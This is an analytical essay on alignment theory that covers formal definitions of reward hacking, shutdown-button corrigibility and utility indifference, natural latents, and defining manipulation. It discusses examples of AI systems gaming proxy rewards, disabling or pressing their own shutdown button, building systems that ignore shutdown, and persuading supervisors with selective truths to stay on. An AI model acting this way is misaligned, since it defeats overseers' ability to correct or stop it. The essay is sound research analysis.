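Designers often train an AI system on a proxy reward because they can't write down exactly what they want. Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law in which the system gets a high proxy reward by doing something its designers don't want. In one well-known case, a system playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the course.

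Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise it is unhackable. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen.

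The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.9. Their proxy values are 1 and 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives all policies the same value. Their abstract mentions only the second possibility, but the theorem allows both. Expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless two non-constant linear functions increase in the same direction, one rises and the other falls along some direction. If a set contains all the policies close to some policy, a small step from that policy in this direction stays within the set.

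Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't help, since there is still room for small changes in policy. For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues stated that if the set contains at least two different behaviours, any reward function can be paired with a second one that is unhackable with respect to it and neither indifferent nor equivalent. This fails for a set of two policies that the first function ranks differently, because any second function that isn't indifferent must either agree with that ranking, which makes it equivalent, or reverse it, which makes the pair hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version, which requires that the policies' frequencies don't all lie on one line.

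The impossibility result depends on the definition's phrase "there are policies π and π′". A robot trained on the attic-and-bedroom proxy would end up cleaning both rooms, which is worth at least 2 to its owner. The proxy still counts as hackable because of two policies that the robot would have no reason to stop at. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and point out that a proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change. They suggest ignoring small losses or considering how likely training is to reach a policy.

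The theorem is still worth having because, like a proof that only constant functions satisfy a certain condition, it gives people a reason to stop looking for interesting examples. It also shows that any useful guarantee has to restrict the policies or the amount of optimisation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restricts the policies severely, applying the definition only to the policy that is optimal for the proxy and a reference policy. Applied this way, the definition tests whether optimising the proxy has made things worse than they were under the reference policy.

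### Reward hacking relative to a base policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a new definition of reward hacking. They wanted it to exclude reward functions that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward multiplied by −1, and to specify how bad the outcome must be to count as hacking. They used a base policy, such as typical human driving, for both purposes. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

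In a traffic simulation, for example, the true reward is short journey times and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally. A system trained on average speed had its cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The definition leads to a bound. Let ΔT and ΔP be the changes in true and proxy reward from the base policy to a new one, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

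ΔT ≥ (1/r) · (ΔP − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's distribution of states and actions is from the base policy's. The bound comes from writing the standardised proxy as r times the standardised true reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². Optimising the proxy does harm only if it shifts the policy towards states and actions where the error is large. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy at distance χ² can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²)χ²).

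Suppose a system takes a single action, proxy scores are normally distributed under the base policy, and r = 0.8. If the system picks at random from the top-scoring half of ordinary actions, χ² is 1 and the proxy rises by about 0.80. The true reward must then rise by at least (0.80 − 0.60)/0.8, or about 0.25. If it picks from the top tenth, χ² is 9 and the proxy rises by about 1.75, but the amount to subtract is 1.80, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. This system is a quantilizer, like the one in Demski's example, and its users can likewise use the bound to judge how much optimisation pressure is too much.

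Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method, which maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². Developers who train language models on human feedback already penalise moving away from a base policy, but they usually measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' choices of action. Policies that choose similar actions can still reach very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, giving slightly less insulin each time eventually took patients far outside the healthy range. The new penalty therefore compares the states as well as the actions.

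They tested the method in five settings. These are the median true rewards over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
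| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy led to hacking in every setting. Including states in the penalty helped a lot in the glucose and tomato settings. The evidence that χ² penalties work better than KL penalties is weaker. In the pandemic setting, a KL penalty on states alone did best, at −10.24. For the language model, where the two kinds of penalty on states and actions are equivalent, the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The "true" reward there was also a larger reward model, which Laidlaw and colleagues found a system could hack too. The table uses the best penalty strength for each method, which can't be chosen this way without measuring the true reward.

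The definition is tailored, since correlation under a base policy is exactly what the proof requires. It is still much better supported than the correlation in Wentworth's story. A policy's return is an average of rewards, so the bound has to concern the rewards themselves, and the correlation of their exponentials would not work instead. Laidlaw and colleagues also state the definition's purpose, and they took three of their settings from other researchers' earlier work on reward hacking. The penalty on states also succeeded, a further consequence of the definition that might not have held. The tailoring is sound for the purpose of improving on a base policy without making things worse.

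The definition is less convincing as an account of what reward hacking is. Any positive correlation with the true reward, however small, makes a reward function a proxy, and the choice of base policy determines what counts as hacking. If the base policy is bad enough, a system can blatantly exploit its proxy and still earn more true reward than the base policy, which the definition does not count as hacking. In the pandemic setting, the penalised system scored −11.17 and so avoided hacking by this definition, though training on the true reward reached −2.65. Using the bound also requires estimating r, which means measuring the true reward on at least some of the base policy's behaviour.

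## Alignment theory: corrigibility and abstraction

Designers who can't write down exactly what they want from an AI system could build one that lets them correct it. Alignment researchers call such a system corrigible. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) informally describes it as a system that tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage. When it modifies itself or builds other systems, it preserves its programmers' ability to correct it. If the idea of instrumental convergence is right, most goals give a system a reason to resist correction.

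Soares and colleagues studied a small part of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. Its programmers have a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into one function U that meets five desiderata:

- If someone presses the button, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
- The agent has no incentive to stop anyone from pressing the button.
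- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
- It has an incentive to build other systems only if they also obey the button.
- Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues said only that a solution must meet at least their five conditions for corrigibility, and they knew of no function that met all five. Shannon, by contrast, proved that his conditions for entropy single out one formula.

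### Utility indifference

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 in the first case and 3 in the second, and the two cases are equally likely. Its expected utility is 6.5 if it leaves the button alone, but 9 if it disables the button and loses 1 unit of utility by doing so. If it expected 20 instead of 3 from shutting down, it would have an incentive to get the button pressed, and it might do something alarming to make that happen.

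Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person watching an AI system with a finger on a detonator. The system has a reason to seize the detonator, so Armstrong proposed making it indifferent to whether the detonator is used. Soares and colleagues do this for the button by adding a compensating term to U_S, which is 7 in the example. The agent then expects a utility of 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it would lose 1 by disabling the button and gain nothing.

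In general, let a be what the agent does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The compensation is

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The compensation depends on the agent's prospects, so if they rise from 10 to 50, the compensation rises from 7 to 47. The agent still shuts down after the button is pressed, because its actions can no longer change the compensation.

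This term is tailored to the second and third desiderata. One writes down the equality the proof needs and solves for f. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* emphasises that the results in the 2015 paper are straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility and don't rely on anything unique to shutdown. A similar term could make an agent indifferent to whether it rains. Nothing in the formula is specific to accepting correction, and this causes problems once the agent has options beyond disabling the button.

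With the compensation, the agent's expected utility is E[U_N | not pressed; a]. Until it learns whether the button has been pressed, it therefore acts like an agent that maximises U_N and is certain that nobody will press it. For example, if the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, it might choose between software that obeys the button, with a U_N of 9.9, and software that ignores it, with a U_N of 10. If someone pressed the button, U_S would be 3 with the obedient software and −1,000 with the software that ignores the button. The compensation is then 6.9 for the obedient software and 1,010 for the other, so the agent's expected utility is 9.9 with the obedient software and 10 with the other, whether or not the button is pressed. The agent therefore chooses the software that ignores the button, which leaves nobody able to stop the machinery and violates the fourth desideratum.

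The agent may also press its own button. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third desideratum. If an existing arm pressed the button on heads, the agent would have an incentive to remove it, which violates the second.

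Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable. The agent behaves as if pressing the button after bad luck prevented the bad luck, which they compared to the "managing the news" for which Lewis criticised evidential decision theory. An agent that reasoned about the effects of its actions might avoid this. The machinery problem looked harder, because the method works by compensating the agent for whatever it loses by being shut down. They report that another version by Armstrong avoids this failure but makes an agent take bad gambles, as if it had false beliefs.

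They also found that the desiderata were unclear. The fifth requires the agent to "otherwise" maximise U_N, but doesn't specify how much U_N it should give up to satisfy the fourth. An agent that prioritised preserving its shutdown behaviour above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. "Shut down" also needs a definition. If the agent is putting up a building, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building safely could keep parts of the agent running for days.

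A designer could patch U by adding penalties for actions such as deceiving people or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues rejected this too. A penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to look for ways to mislead people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared such patches to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

### Rewarding deference

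*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses five separate utilities to meet the same list of desiderata. In the basic model, an assistant can act immediately, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The first utility is 1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative. The others, in decreasing order of weight, reward keeping the off switch usable, saying only true things, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The gaps between the weights are meant to ensure that no success at the task can make up for failing to wait. Any system the assistant creates inherits all five utilities, which meets the fourth desideratum.

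Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in this model waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch usable. The result about waiting is close to what the first utility stipulates. The proposal is still clearer than a single reward that mixes obedience with usefulness, because designers can see which one takes priority. But the truthfulness utility depends only on whether each statement is true, so an assistant that told its supervisors only the true facts in favour of leaving it switched on would still receive the maximum truthfulness utility.

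A multi-step theorem bounds the probability of a violation when the assistant has learned its utilities imperfectly, but its conditions are very restrictive. One requires a safety margin, which is always smaller than the fourth weight α₄, to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate and M is more than the sum of the first four weights. Since α₄ is the smallest of those weights, M is more than 4α₄. So γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/8, and γ less than 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only agents that value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now, which excludes almost any agent that plans ahead.

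Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt had earlier proposed a different definition, which Nayebi summarises as three conditions. Obedience means the system shuts down when told to. Vigilance means the human tells it to shut down whenever the available evidence suggests that this would be better than letting it act. Caution means shutting down immediately does no harm on average. Together these guarantee that people don't lose by using the system. Vigilance is a condition on the human, so work on the system alone cannot satisfy the definition. Nayebi proves that without such assumptions, an assistant can be corrigible but harmful, or incorrigible but beneficial.

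It may also be impossible to check whether an agent meets an exact definition of corrigibility. For any computer program, one can imagine an agent that disables its off switch if the program ever stops and otherwise does nothing. Deciding whether this agent will ever misbehave requires deciding whether the program will stop, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every program. Nayebi uses this argument to show that no general test exists, but also shows that testing for a limited number of steps is feasible.

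### Natural latents

Other sets of utilities could satisfy the same five desiderata, so meeting them is weak evidence that a definition captures corrigibility. Wentworth has looked for stronger support by studying abstraction, the process of forming concepts that leave out detail. He discusses his plan to understand agency this way in an AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022).

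Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one observer's concept must be available to another. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities they don't observe directly. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
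- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Temperature is their standard example. Two distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, and you can estimate it very precisely from either chunk. Once you know it, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk tell you practically nothing more about the other.

For an exact case, suppose two newspapers print the result S of the same coin toss. The first also prints the result A of a separate toss, and the second prints the result B of another. S is a natural latent because each paper reveals it (redundancy) and the papers are independent given S (mediation). The pair (S, A) satisfies mediation but not redundancy, since the second paper doesn't reveal A. A constant satisfies redundancy but not mediation.

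The main theorem is that any latent variable satisfying mediation determines every latent variable satisfying redundancy. Suppose Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since they are also always equal, they must be constant given Λ, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

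A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so any two natural latents determine each other. In the newspaper example, S is unique except for relabelling, such as writing 0 for heads instead of 1. Alice's natural latent is also a function of any latent variable Bob uses that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove the converse too: if Alice's latent variable is a function of every such variable, it must satisfy redundancy. This is because Bob could use X₁ or X₂, which each trivially satisfy mediation, so Alice's latent variable must be a function of each one alone.

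This is better support than a list of desirable properties. Translation between observers is a reason to want such concepts, and the theorem shows that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee it. But the converse depends on letting Bob choose an odd latent variable such as X₁. If we knew more about how Bob thinks, Alice might need only a weaker condition to guarantee translation.

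The definition also leaves open how to divide the world into observations, and Alice and Bob must agree on this. In the newspaper example, we could put the two printed copies of S in one group and A and B in the other. These groups are independent, so the only natural latent is a constant. Dividing by newspaper is more sensible, but the definition doesn't require it. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture observations separated in space or time, which is reasonable for a gas but less helpful for an idea such as fairness.

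### When the observations almost agree

Now let X₁ and X₂ be single bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that agree 90% of the time. All four combinations are possible. By redundancy, Λ must have the same value for (0, 0) and (0, 1), because X₁ is the same in both. Likewise, Λ must have the same value for any two combinations that share X₁ or X₂, so it must be constant across all four. But conditioning on a constant doesn't make the bits independent, so no exact natural latent exists.

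Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow errors, measured in bits. The mediation error is the mutual information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one observation, whichever leaves more. Here are the errors for three candidates:

| Candidate for Λ | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| a constant | 0.53 | 0 |
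| X₁ itself | 0 | 0.47 |
| a hidden coin that each bit copies with a 5.3% chance of error | 0 | 0.30 |

Under the approximate theorem, a latent variable satisfying mediation determines one satisfying redundancy, with remaining uncertainty of at most the first variable's mediation error plus twice the second's redundancy error. If Alice uses the hidden coin and Bob uses any latent variable with no mediation error, this guarantee is weak, because up to 0.60 of the coin's 1 bit may remain uncertain given Bob's variable. If Alice uses X₁ and Bob uses X₂, their latent variables differ a tenth of the time, and the two bits provide no basis for preferring either choice. If the bits agreed 99.9% of the time, the redundancy error for X₁ would be only about 0.01.

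The theorem is more useful with plenty of data. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually give the same answer, and the redundancy error is about 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the bias determines Carol's answer to within about 0.12 bits.

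Their error bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, so they recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500. They expect the die's bias to be an approximate natural latent between the batches. Strictly, one has to round the bias first, because no finite number of rolls determines all its digits. Coarse rounding leaves the batches dependent, since each still carries information about where in the rounded range the bias lies, but fine rounding makes the last digit hard to determine from one batch. The definition doesn't specify how far to round, so its user has to choose that also.

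As in the wiretap schemes, a tiny error in bits can hide something important. Suppose the first newspaper also prints a warning in one issue in a million. S is still an exact natural latent. S together with the warning has no mediation error and hardly any redundancy error, so by the theorem it is nearly equivalent to S alone. But an observer who translated one into the other would lose every warning.

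Sam Eisenstat has proposed a rival theory called condensation. Roughly, it scores a whole set of latent variables by how efficiently they organise information for someone who may need only part of it. A score can rank imperfect descriptions of the two bits, all of which fail the exact conditions for a natural latent.

### Advice and manipulation

Temperature is a good candidate for a natural latent because many parts of the world carry the same information about it. Manipulation, which a corrigible system must avoid, may be a very different kind of concept. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) points out that a system could leave its shutdown button alone but persuade people not to want to press it. A definition that forbids this has to distinguish manipulation from good advice, which can also change what people want.

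Byrnes thinks people base this distinction on a mistaken idea of free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action back to Bob's will, not Ahmed's. This treats a person's will as having no causes, but everyone's desires have causes, and the distinction might make little sense to an AI system that understood them well. People also choose between "influence" and "manipulation" according to whether they approve. For example, the title *How to Win Friends and Influence People* uses "influence" rather than "manipulate".

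He considers several substitutes. One, which Max Harms proposed as a stopgap, compares what people value with what they would have valued if the system had done nothing, and penalises any difference. Harms admitted that this would discourage even a harmless talk about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that his penalty covers only what people value for its own sake. A system could tell you that a shop is closed, which changes your plans, but it shouldn't tell you intense stories about pigs suffering to change how much you care about them. Byrnes then conceded that he may have overstated the problem, though he still had no idea how to train the kind of system he studies to avoid changing those values.

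Another substitute, similar to utility indifference, is for the system to give people relevant information without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes doubts that a system could explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understood, and understanding often changes what people want. One reader suggested that the system could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments, but not to reach any particular conclusion. This is a more promising target, although someone still has to decide which evidence to present first and how much is enough.

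Other readers thought they could define manipulation without mentioning free will. One described a case in which A tells H falsehoods or partial truths, and H predictably forms false beliefs and acts on them in a way that serves A. That is a reasonable account of deception, but it doesn't cover changing someone's desires by telling them true things. Another reader, who wrote the post *Legitimate Deliberation*, proposed asking whether people would trust the opinions they expect to have later. Many people avoid heroin although they know they would want more once they tried it, because they don't regard that change of mind as legitimate. This reader expected a full account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values.

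Byrnes guesses that none of these concepts has what Wentworth calls a True Name, or at least not one that would help with alignment. His evidence is a series of failed attempts, which can't show that the next one will fail. But he doesn't need to show that to support his point. He thinks researchers shouldn't start by assuming that manipulation is like a sock, which obviously exists even if nobody can define it mathematically.

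### Searching without experiments

Altair (2025) argues in *Agent foundations* that his own work doesn't need experiments to find out whether such definitions exist. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and building one just to study it would be too dangerous. He thinks existing AI models don't display what he wants to understand. He also thinks researchers already have enough information about agents, much as a set of axioms already settles whether a conjecture is true, but lack understanding. His model is the theory of computation, which Turing worked out without experiments, and he notes that people worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

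A commenter on the essay replies that such successes are a biased sample, because people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the much larger amount that didn't. The commenter also objects that there are already agents to study. Humans and current AI models behave like ideal agents in some ways and not in others. A theory that doesn't apply to either may not apply to the first powerful AI systems.

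A defender listed concepts that came from thought rather than experiment, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, Galileo's instantaneous velocity and Turing machines, and pointed out that most experiments also lead nowhere. The critic answered that scientists refined these ideas by testing them, and that approaches without experiments have always failed. That last claim is too strong, since Turing's definition of computability gained acceptance without experiments. But a bad definition of computability would have had clear counterexamples, and researchers don't have comparable agreement about which systems are corrigible.

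The critic also suspected that computation is unusually easy to formalise. Most people can recognise a crab, but nobody expects a formula for exactly how strange a crab can be before it stops being one. Wentworth could reply, as he did to the reader of his 2021 essay, that the definition should then be fuzzy too. Ghosts are a harder case, because people mean roughly the same thing by the word but there is nothing in the world for a definition to match. If Byrnes is right about free will, the everyday idea of manipulation is partly like this, and agreement about it would show only that people share the same mistake.

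Evidence can help tell these cases apart. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that researchers can successfully merge parts of different neural networks. These findings suggest that different minds form similar concepts, but not that those concepts are natural latents. Testing that would require measuring whether the observations are independent given the concept and whether each observation reveals the concept.

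Evidence also matters to the best argument that corrigibility has an exact definition. The argument appears in a reply to Byrnes, evidently by Wentworth. A general intelligence solves problems by dividing them into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could take over the parts working on others, the whole system would stop functioning. So any general intelligence must have some way for its parts to work together without manipulating each other, and there may be one natural way to do it. The reply includes the caveat that this argument doesn't identify what that way is.

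Another reader objected that human brains don't work like this. Recordings of neural activity suggest that people devote most of their brain to one subproblem at a time, so there are no separate parts to protect from each other. A third reader thought the argument survived, because a person's later self still has to serve the same goals. Someone who needs to buy food might set a reminder, but doesn't consider making themselves vomit to get hungrier and buy more. Byrnes thinks this restraint comes from keeping the larger goal in mind and learning from mistakes. If so, the lesson for AI is only that a system should keep its supervisor's preferences in mind, and researchers still have to say which preferences count after the system has helped change them.
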